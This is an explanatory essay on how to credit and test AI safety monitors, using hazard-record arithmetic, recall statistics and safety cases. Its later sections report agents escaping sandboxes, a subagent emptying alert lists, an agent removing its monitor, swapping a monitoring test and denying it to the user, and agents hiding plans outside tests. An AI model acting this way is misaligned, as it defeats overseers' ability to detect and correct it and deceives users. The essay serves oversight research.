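Response-time targets can hide gaps in monitoring coverage. Virtualization Review reports that OpenAI aims to produce an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching the monitoring system. This target doesn't count activity that never reaches the system, so a company could meet it every time while whole workloads ran unmonitored. Measuring the 30 minutes from the agent's action would avoid this problem.

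Even a company's intended monitoring coverage usually has exceptions. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI monitors "most workloads" for models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking but that are below the level of GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI reports that when outside customers use OpenAI's most cyber-capable models, the monitoring covers requests with tools made through one programming interface but not those made through another. A hazard record should list these exceptions by name, because no monitor covers a harmful event that occurs in one of them.

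### Seeded events that end with a person

A seeded event is a harmless imitation of the hazard. For instance, testers might have an agent copy a file of fake passwords to an address they control. They send this activity through the same route as real work, without warning the responders, and follow it until somebody pauses the agent.

Suppose testers plant 200 such events. The reviewer model receives 196 of them and flags 180. Later layers dismiss 30 of these as false alarms, so 150 reach a person, who pauses the agent within half an hour in 120 cases. The reviewer's recall is 92% of the events it received, but the whole chain works for only 60% of the events planted. A company that tested only the reviewer would not find the larger losses, which occur after the reviewer has flagged an event.

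A seeded test should end with the pause because an alert can reach the responders and still have no effect, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. A test that ended when the alert arrived would have passed that day.

Testers also have to plant events at night and at weekends. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the hours in a week, and events planted only during office hours would never show how long an alert waits on a Saturday.

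These tests take up responders' time, and people who have sat through many drills may assume that the next alert is another drill. Engineers may also write a rule to keep test alerts out of the incident statistics. A rule that is too broad will also remove real alerts, so the test programme itself needs an entry in the hazard record.

### Counting missed judgements

To measure recall, testers need events they already know to be harmful, so that they can count how many the monitor flags. According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but does not publish the detection rates. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors, and audits of current internal traffic.

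An audit examines real activity that the monitor has already cleared. OpenAI's random 5% check on its activation probes is an automatic audit. If the probes miss 20 events involving the same kind of harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the reviewer. The reviewer must still recognise it, and anything that both the probes and the reviewer miss stays hidden. People are a more independent check than a second model, but they read far more slowly.

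Audits can miss a monitor's failures when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor clears a million transcripts and flags 100 that prove harmful. Auditors read 2,000 of the cleared transcripts and find nothing wrong. Up to about 0.15% of the cleared transcripts could still be harmful, or 1,500 in total, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%. Auditors can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on activity where harm is more likely or would be worse, such as the actions of agents with administrator access.

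### What a clean run of tests supports

A labelled test set doesn't have this problem, because every event in it is harmful. If a monitor misses a fraction m of harmful events, and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below m if a monitor that missed that many would get through the tests without a miss at most 5% of the time:

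(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a miss rate of 10%, the smallest n that satisfies this is 29, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. For 1% it is 299.

| Tests, all caught | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | Below 10% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answers. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need 299 tests with no misses, or 473 tests with one miss.

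The formula assumes that each test is an independent, random draw from the harmful events that the monitor will encounter in service. Testers who make 300 tests by rewording ten original transcripts may have little more than ten independent tests, and ten tests without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

Real events may also differ from the tests. Suppose that in 5% of harmful events an agent spreads a theft over several days, and that the monitor always misses these events but no test includes one. The true miss rate is then at least 5%, however many tests the monitor passes. Engineers would call this a test-independent failure.

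An AI agent can recognise that it is being tested, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as "eval-awareness". Suppose an agent, intentionally or not, writes out its plans in full when it recognises a test but leaves them out in real work. The monitor catches all 299 harmful events in the tests but only 60% in real work. The test results would support a miss rate below 1%, but the actual rate would be 40%.

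Testers can show the monitor recorded transcripts, so that no agent is running that could recognise the test. But recordings contain only what agents have done before, and invented transcripts may be too easy to judge. The monitor might flag a fake theft because the file is called "secret passwords", a name real files seldom have. A live test is closer to real work, but the agent could recognise it, so testers have reason to use both methods.

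### A monitor tested on simulated pedestrians

Testers can arrange difficult conditions in a simulator and know what the monitor should have caught. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a simulator to test their Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks an AI component's output at run time. They claim FAME detected 93.5% of critical safety violations that would otherwise have been silent.

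The component was YOLOv4, an image-recognition model used to detect pedestrians in images from a simulated car's camera. The rule covered any object the model classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the model had to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the camera's frames. Checking the rule took less than 0.1% of the processor time that the model used.

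Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary drives and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or street furniture that partly hid the pedestrians. In the difficult drives, the model failed the safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one case, glare from a low sun made the model lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised a violation because a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

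The ordinary drives produced no false alarms, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. They give no range for the detection rate. The same statistical method gives one of about 79% to 99%, which is wide because it is based on only 31 failures.

In both missed cases, the model confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so it had nothing to check. Yang and Wang call this "a specification gap, not a monitor failure". The distinction helps an engineer correct the fault, but the pedestrian was as unprotected as if the monitor had failed.

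The way Yang and Wang counted failures is a more serious limit. They logged a failure when the model's output violated the safety rule, and the monitor checks the same rule, so the 93.5% largely measures how well the monitor applies its own rule. The 31 failures could leave out dangerous errors that don't violate the rule, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian. The result also covers only detection, since Yang and Wang did not report whether a flag would have stopped the car in time.

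They acknowledge that they tested one model and one family of rules in one simulator. The approach will probably be harder to use on AI agents, because engineers can define losing sight of a pedestrian in metres and frames but have no comparable definition of deception.

### The Hugging Face replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, and published the results on 29 October 2026. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach came more than 30 hours after the first escape. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to the Tribune.

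The replay shows that the monitors can now recognise this particular sequence of events, and a failure would have been alarming. But it is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar events, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it had learned from the same incident. Diario TI adds that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result.

The replay also left out two steps that failed in the summer. In July the monitors were not connected to the evaluations, but in the replay OpenAI supplied them with the recordings. The replay ended with an alert, so the 30-hour margin assumes that someone would have acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

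OpenAI could get better evidence by leaving the monitors unchanged and testing them on incidents discovered afterwards. The incidents that went undiscovered for ten days and three weeks would also be useful, provided nobody had used them to adjust the monitors.

The September escape is stronger evidence because it placed a real demand on the monitors. Business Today reports that a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, and the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune. Detection, review and response all worked, and the agent had escaped by a different route from the one used in July.

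Still, it was another escape to the internet, and by then OpenAI had good reason to look for those. By the zero-miss formula, one success in one attempt supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 95%. The case also came to light because the monitors caught it. An escape they missed would appear in OpenAI's account only if someone discovered it another way.

Outside assessors may add to this evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months. The team will assess, among others, the claims that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask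 it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

### Retesting after a change

A recall figure applies to a particular combination of reviewer model, instructions, threshold and monitored model, and changing any of them can make it wrong.

The effect of a new threshold is the easiest to check. If the reviewer gives each transcript a suspicion score, testers can keep the scores from the last test and count how many harmful transcripts score above the new threshold. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful transcripts score above 0.5 and 78 score above 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce false alarms would lower recall from 90% to 78%.

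After the reviewer model or its instructions change, testers should rerun the old test set so that they can compare the two versions on the same events. The set has to be large enough to reveal a drop in recall. A monitor whose recall had fallen to 90% would still catch all of 20 test events about 12% of the time. Testers also need to withhold some events from the engineers who tune the instructions. Otherwise, the engineers might adjust the instructions until the monitor passes, and the test would have the same weakness as the Hugging Face replay.

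When the monitored model changes, the old test set can be misleading. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was unintentional. An unchanged monitor would score as well as before on transcripts from an earlier model, which contain fuller reasoning, even if it was missing more of what Astra did. Testers therefore need transcripts from the new model, and can collect the first ones in an isolated environment before giving it real work.

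New transcripts would also help to interpret OpenAI's figures. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from Astra's. As with Astra's lower number of flags in the coding simulation, Astra may have produced fewer such instructions, or the monitor may have missed more of them. Testers could correct both percentages for missed instructions by measuring the monitor's recall on labelled summaries from each model.

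*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including methods that read a model's activations. A company that adopts an activation-based monitor will need a new labelled test set to measure its recall, because the figure for a monitor that reads text does not apply to it.

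## How much credit an AI monitor can be given

Testers can measure a reviewer model's recall, but a hazard analysis has to credit the whole chain, from the agent's action to the person who stops it. The record entry below is for a monitor on an imaginary company's internal coding agent, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### A record entry for a coding agent's monitor

The hazard is that the agent, while doing ordinary programming work, obtains access that nobody gave it and uses it to damage a system or take data. A reviewer model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and alerts an on-call engineer, who can stop the agent. Five things have to go right to prevent the damage, and the chance of each assumes that the earlier ones have gone right:

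| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The monitor covers the activity in which the event occurs | 0.95 |
| The monitor is running | 0.99 |
| The reviewer flags the event | 0.90 |
| The alert reaches the engineer | 0.99 |
| The engineer stops the agent in time | 0.90 |

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

The monitor prevents about three quarters of the harmful events, so it reduces the risk about fourfold, even though no step in the chain fails more than one time in ten. Engineers at a process plant would not credit it as a layer of protection, because the usual minimum is a tenfold reduction.

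The chances have to be conditional because the monitor's failures may be related to the agent's. If the reviewer tends to crash on very long transcripts, and agents tend to go wrong during long tasks, then a monitor that runs 99% of the time will be running for fewer than 99% of the harmful events.

The full entry uses the same ten fields as the entry for the petrol tank:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
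| Hazard and demand | An internal coding agent gains unauthorised access and uses it to damage a system or take data. About two attempts a year, usually with several hours between the first unauthorised step and the damage. |
| Function credited | The reviewer reads each stretch of work as it ends and alerts the on-call engineer, who stops the agent within two hours of its first unauthorised step. |
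| Silent failure modes | (a) A workload runs without the monitor, perhaps because an agent started it. (b) The reviewer crashes, or the software records its errors as "no flag". (c) The reviewer judges a harmful event harmless. (d) A person or an agent changes who receives the alerts. (e) The engineer dismisses a true alert or responds late. |
| How and how soon revealed | (a) A daily comparison of running workloads with monitored ones. (b) A heartbeat reveals a crash within 5 minutes, and a weekly count of reviews reveals hidden errors. (c) A monthly labelled test. Misses on unfamiliar kinds of harm may stay hidden indefinitely. (d) and (e) Weekly seeded events at varied hours. |
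| Last test and result | 3 November 2026. The reviewer flagged 270 of 300 labelled events. Engineers stopped the agent in time in 36 of the 40 seeded events that reached them. |
| Shared dependencies | The reviewer and the agent come from the same family of models. The agent can edit the files that configure the monitor. The same engineer answers alerts from the network monitor. |
| Credit and evidence | Miss rate 0.25, a risk reduction of 4, leaving about one harmful event every two years. Recall and response come from the tests above, and the other three chances are estimates. |
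| Action when down | The on-call engineer pauses every agent that can change live systems or reach the internet. |
| Owner | Head of agent security, by name |
| Events that void the credit | A new agent model or reviewer model; new reviewer instructions or a new threshold; a new tool or permission for the agent; the discovery of an unmonitored workload; a missed test; any change that an agent makes to the monitor, its alerts or its tests; 90 days since the last full test. |

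Unlike petrol in a tank, a coding agent may be able to alter the system that monitors it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes the two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, without posting anything there. When the monitor on this work stalled, the agent initially decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision, and the subagent emptied the lists of people who received the alerts. The monitor kept running and recording its findings, so a heartbeat could not have revealed the change.

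In the second case, an agent was adapting some software and had been told never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that would fail if the monitor was present. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

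OpenAI has also seen several cases of an agent launching a new workload with monitoring turned off. The monitor still covered the agent, but not the new workload. A company that finds such a workload can no longer treat its 0.95 as stable, because its agents can change that figure.

A new agent model voids the credit because it may be harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra was. The 90-day limit is for changes that nobody thought to report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside assessors' findings about a company's internal monitoring may go out of date fairly quickly, because companies keep changing their set-ups. A thorough outside review is also expensive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site examining the Hugging Face incident but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Routine tests by the company's own staff should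 cost far less.

### Which steps limit the credit

The obvious way to earn more credit is to improve the reviewer, but this helps less than one might expect:

| Change to the example | Miss rate | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.246 | 4.1 |
| Recall rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.170 | 5.9 |
| Timely response rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.170 | 5.9 |
| Both rise to 0.99 | 0.087 | 11.4 |

Even a reviewer that never missed anything would reduce the risk only by a factor of 6.2, because it cannot flag activity it does not receive or make the engineer respond sooner. With both improvements, the monitor passes the tenfold minimum, but the company then has to show that engineers stop the agent in time 99 times out of 100. To support that with 95% confidence, the engineers would have to respond in time to all 299 of 299 seeded events.

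The 0.95 for coverage also has to be the share of harmful events that are monitored. That share can be much lower than the monitored share of all activity, as in the Hugging Face evaluations. If harmful events are ten times as common in the unmonitored 5% of activity as in the rest, the risk reduction falls from 4.1 to 2.1. If they are 100 times as common, it falls to about 1.15.

The last step depends on the hazard. If the engineer could stop only one database deletion in ten, the same monitor would reduce that risk by a factor of 1.09. A company therefore needs a separate entry for each hazard, even if one monitor watches for all of them.

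In a large company, the fourth step may involve filtering alerts as well as delivering them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of these, chosen after automated filtering and with the help of AI summaries. Other models therefore mostly determine which alerts reach a person. If the filters in the imaginary company discarded one true flag in three, the chance that an alert arrives would fall from 0.99 to 0.66, and the risk reduction would be only 2.

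Reviewing one flag in 2,000 does not in itself show that Anthropic's monitoring is weak. If very few flags are serious, a good filter could find all of those. To tell whether its filters are that good, the company would need to know what share of harmful transcripts they keep. Pistillo and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the volume and speed of agents' work force reviewers either to approve it without real scrutiny or to delegate more of the review to AI.

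They also question estimates of the demand rate, reporting that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If evaluations can fail in this way, good results cannot support an estimate of only two harmful attempts a year. The monitor might still reduce the risk fourfold, but nobody would know how large the remaining risk was.

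### Adding a second monitor

Suppose the company adds a second, identical monitor, so that an alert from either can lead the engineer to stop the agent. Each misses 0.246 of harmful events. If they failed independently, both would miss an event with probability 0.246², or 0.060, and the monitors would reduce risk by a factor of about 17.

But if the two monitors receive the same activity, 5% of harmful events reach neither. Of the events that reach both, each monitor fails to prevent 0.206, so the combined miss rate is:

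0.05 + 0.95 × 0.206² ≈ 0.090

The shared coverage gap alone therefore increases the miss rate by half. The two monitors may have other things in common:

| What the two monitors share | Miss rate | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.060 | 17 |
| The coverage gap | 0.090 | 11 |
| The coverage gap and the engineer | 0.157 | 6.4 |
| The coverage gap, the engineer and every missed judgement | 0.231 | 4.3 |

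In the third row, one engineer receives both alerts, and if that engineer is asleep or busy, neither alert helps. In the last row, both reviewers also miss exactly the same events. The second monitor then protects only against crashes and lost alerts, and raises the risk reduction from 4.1 to 4.3.

Two copies of one model that read the same transcript with the same instructions will probably be close to the last row. The company could use another developer's model as the second reviewer, but how much that would help depends on how often different models miss the same things.

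### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

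Models from the same company tended to agree more, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. The two best monitors a company can buy may therefore be less independent than two mediocre ones.

These figures cannot be used directly in the table above, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the table uses the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. A monitor either flags an event or does not, so two monitors that both miss an event always agree.

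Another of their experiments comes closer. It simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. In the simulation, around 20% were. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' agreement may not all have been error. But the result shows that when a system relies on at least one of many models to pick something out, assuming independence can greatly understate the chance that none of them will.

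Later evidence also suggests that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 0.003% of the questions, even if each model had got half of them wrong.

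A company that alerts an engineer only when most of its monitors flag a transcript may therefore do worse than it would with its best monitor alone. If it sends an alert when any monitor raises a flag, it misses an event only when every monitor does, but it also gets every monitor's false alarms. With 15 monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless transcripts, independently of one another, about 14% of harmless transcripts would raise an alert.

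Monitors can also fail together even if they share no parts or training, because some events are harder to judge than others. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful events. If all events are equally difficult and the reviewers judge them independently, both will miss the same 1% of events. Now suppose the reviewers still judge each event independently, but 90% of events are obvious and each reviewer misses only 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each reviewer misses 91% of those. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same 8.3%. The second reviewer adds very little in this case, which can't be seen from recall because each reviewer's recall is 90% in both cases.

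Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that when people and AI systems check for laboratory hazards together, evaluators should report the chance that at least one detects a hazard, how far their errors coincide, and whether people act on the AI's warnings. To measure joint detection by two monitors, testers would show both the same labelled events and count how many both miss. In the example above, both would miss about 83 in 1,000, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

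The paper's illustrative table assumes that failures are independent instead of using such measurements. It combines a person who finds 80% of hazards with an AI that finds 70%, and multiplies 0.2 by 0.3 to get a joint failure rate of 6%. With the same two figures, the true rate could be anything from zero, if the AI finds everything the person misses, to 20%, if it finds nothing new. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when errors become correlated, for example because people accept the AI's mistakes uncritically. The paper also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a 1.8-fold reduction. This result requires no assumption about independence because the researchers measured the doctors and the AI working together.

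The reviewer can share mistakes with the agent as well as with another reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same error itself, and it often overrated models from its own company. A reviewer from the same family as the coding agent might likewise approve an unauthorised action because it misreads the instructions in the same way. Such shared blind spots could weaken the monitor without any collusion. Carlucci and colleagues, in their analysis of a generic AI company, also list collusion between the monitor and the agent as a recognised risk, because both are advanced models of the same general kind.

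### What OpenAI claims for its monitors

The reviewer's recall on real work is the hardest number in the record entry to support. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate, the share of harmful events it misses, on open-ended real-world traffic, and that it would need more targeted evaluations and red-teaming to do so. Its internal monitors may still be very good, but an analyst has no published miss rate to enter in the record.

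OpenAI nevertheless relied partly on monitoring when it decided to restore access to its model for long tasks. By its own account, it first added trajectory monitoring, new evaluations, better alignment on long tasks, and more visibility and control for users. OpenAI therefore gave the monitor some credit, but outsiders cannot tell how much, or whether OpenAI would have restored access without it.

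OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach for all its advanced models. The company combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. During training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, it depends more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what the model can reach). At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient. A company that relies on combined layers has to know which of them could fail together. For example, the agent that emptied the alert lists made the monitor's detection useless and prevented any human response.

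In October 2026 OpenAI announced a stricter requirement. Under the plan, as Help Net Security describes it, each type of workload will need its own safety case for monitoring, and OpenAI will automatically shut down workloads that do not meet this requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Automatic termination would make the first step of the chain fail closed, because a workload without adequate monitoring could not keep running. In the imaginary company, raising coverage from 0.95 to 0.99 would improve the risk reduction only from 4.1 to 4.7 if harm were spread evenly. The same increase would matter much more if harmful events were concentrated in unmonitored workloads, such as those that agents launch themselves. Enforcing the rule will also require a way to establish which workloads are running without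 relying on the agents' reports, since one agent gave a false answer about the monitor.

How much the safety cases help will depend on what evidence OpenAI accepts. A case that only records that a reviewer reads the transcripts would be no better than "high-level switch fitted". A stronger case would give the miss rate for the whole chain, explain how testers measured it, and list the events that would invalidate it.

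### A safety case that relied on human oversight

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The safety case gives no figure for the protection a monitor provides.

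In the first half of this argument, DeepMind gave human oversight a great deal of credit. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. If so, developers can rely on oversight to stop any less stealthy model before it does severe harm.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found little support for that premise. They point to two disasters that required no concealment, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code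 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But Knight Capital shows how little time a responder may have. Even if every part of OpenAI's monitoring met its targets, an agent could continue for 75 minutes, half an hour longer than the Knight Capital incident lasted.

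The reviewers also object that DeepMind did not specify what its oversight consists of in practice, and that AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter for safety. AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, they may produce more than people can review, and copies of one model are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. The people overseeing them suffer from alert fatigue and time pressure, may trust a machine's output too readily, and can be manipulated by what the model writes.

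This criticism has limits, because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have more evidence than it published. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Still, nobody can calculate a miss rate for an oversight process without knowing who checks what, and how quickly.

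Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid, and that DeepMind's safety case explain what behaviour would invalidate it. They reason that the model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, but some of those abilities would also make it more useful, so the developer is trying to improve them and could invalidate the case by succeeding.

They also fault DeepMind for listing weaknesses in its own argument without quantifying the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Yet they rated the strength of DeepMind's evidence in verbal categories such as "weak confirmation" rather than numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic would also not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether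 the results would carry over to real use.

### Whether to put a number on the credit

Whether a company credits its monitor with a numerical risk reduction affects how strong its other safeguards must be. Suppose the imaginary company will accept one harmful event in 20 years. The agent attempts unauthorised access twice a year, so the company needs a 40-fold reduction in risk. It can restrict what the agent's login credentials open, so that most attempts fail. If the monitor gets no credit, the restriction can fail on at most 1 attempt in 40. If the monitor gets credit for a fourfold reduction, and the two fail independently, the restriction can fail on 1 in 10. But if the monitor only halves the risk, the company that chose the weaker restriction will have a harmful event every 10 years on average, while its records still list one every 20 years.

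One view is that analysts should give a number and state how uncertain it is. Radpour argues that dismissing an AI checker because it finds only 60 or 70% of hazards ignores the hazards it would catch that people miss. Numbers also help a company decide what to improve. From those in the record entry, it can see that a faster response would help as much as a better reviewer, which it could not learn from a phrase such as "several layers of protection".

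An analyst can estimate part of the uncertainty from the test results in the entry. With 270 of 300 labelled events flagged, the reviewer's true recall is probably between 86% and 93%. With 36 timely responses out of 40, the true rate is probably between 76% and 97%. The risk reduction is about 2.6 if both are at the bottom of their ranges and about 6.2 if both are at the top. These ranges account for the small number of tests, but not for the possibility that real harmful events look different from the test events, or that the estimates for coverage, running time and delivery are wrong.

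A stricter view is that a monitor should get no numerical credit until operating data support it. An engineer who credits a level switch may be able to cite ten years of failure records for hundreds of identical devices. No reviewer model has such a history, and the company may replace the model, or the agent it watches, within months. OpenAI's difficulty in measuring missed events on real traffic supports this view.

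A company may never get enough operating data to estimate a monitor's recall. The monitor gives no sign when it misses an event, so its own records contain only the events it caught. If serious events are rare, the company would have to wait many years, or suffer a great deal of harm, before it had seen enough of them. Audits and incidents discovered in other ways can fill in some of the missing data, but probably not before the next change of model.

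A third approach is to rely on simpler safeguards that engineers can assess separately. Engineers of critical systems such as aircraft controls expect to understand a component's behaviour almost completely before they depend on it, and nobody understands a large language model that well. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, drawing on work by Bloomfield and Rushby, conclude that testing such a model's behaviour cannot, on its own, provide enough assurance for a deployment where failure would be very serious. Engineers can much more easily analyse a network with no route to the internet, a credential that opens only one set of files, or a backup that the agent has no permission to delete.

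Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has come to consider it responsible to train its most advanced models only if they have no live internet access. It also now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

Simple safeguards also fail, as the July and September escapes showed. OpenAI concluded from the July escape that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A safeguard that is simple in principle may depend on thousands of settings, and an agent that keeps searching may find one that is wrong.

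For the hazard in the record entry, the third approach is still the soundest basis for accepting the risk. The company can set the credential restriction at 1 failure in 40, test it, and keep the monitor without crediting it. It can use the fourfold estimate to decide what to improve, and an error in that estimate would not change the risk it has accepted.

Restricting an agent's access does not prevent every hazard. A coding agent needs permission to change code, and it can use that permission to introduce a serious flaw. A person or program therefore has to judge what the code does, and it is difficult to measure how often that judgement fails. If the company cannot justify a failure rate for the reviewer, it can limit the damage that flawed code could do, for example by first trying each change on an isolated copy of the system. If it cannot limit the damage either, it has to keep the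 agent away from code where an undetected flaw would be unacceptable.
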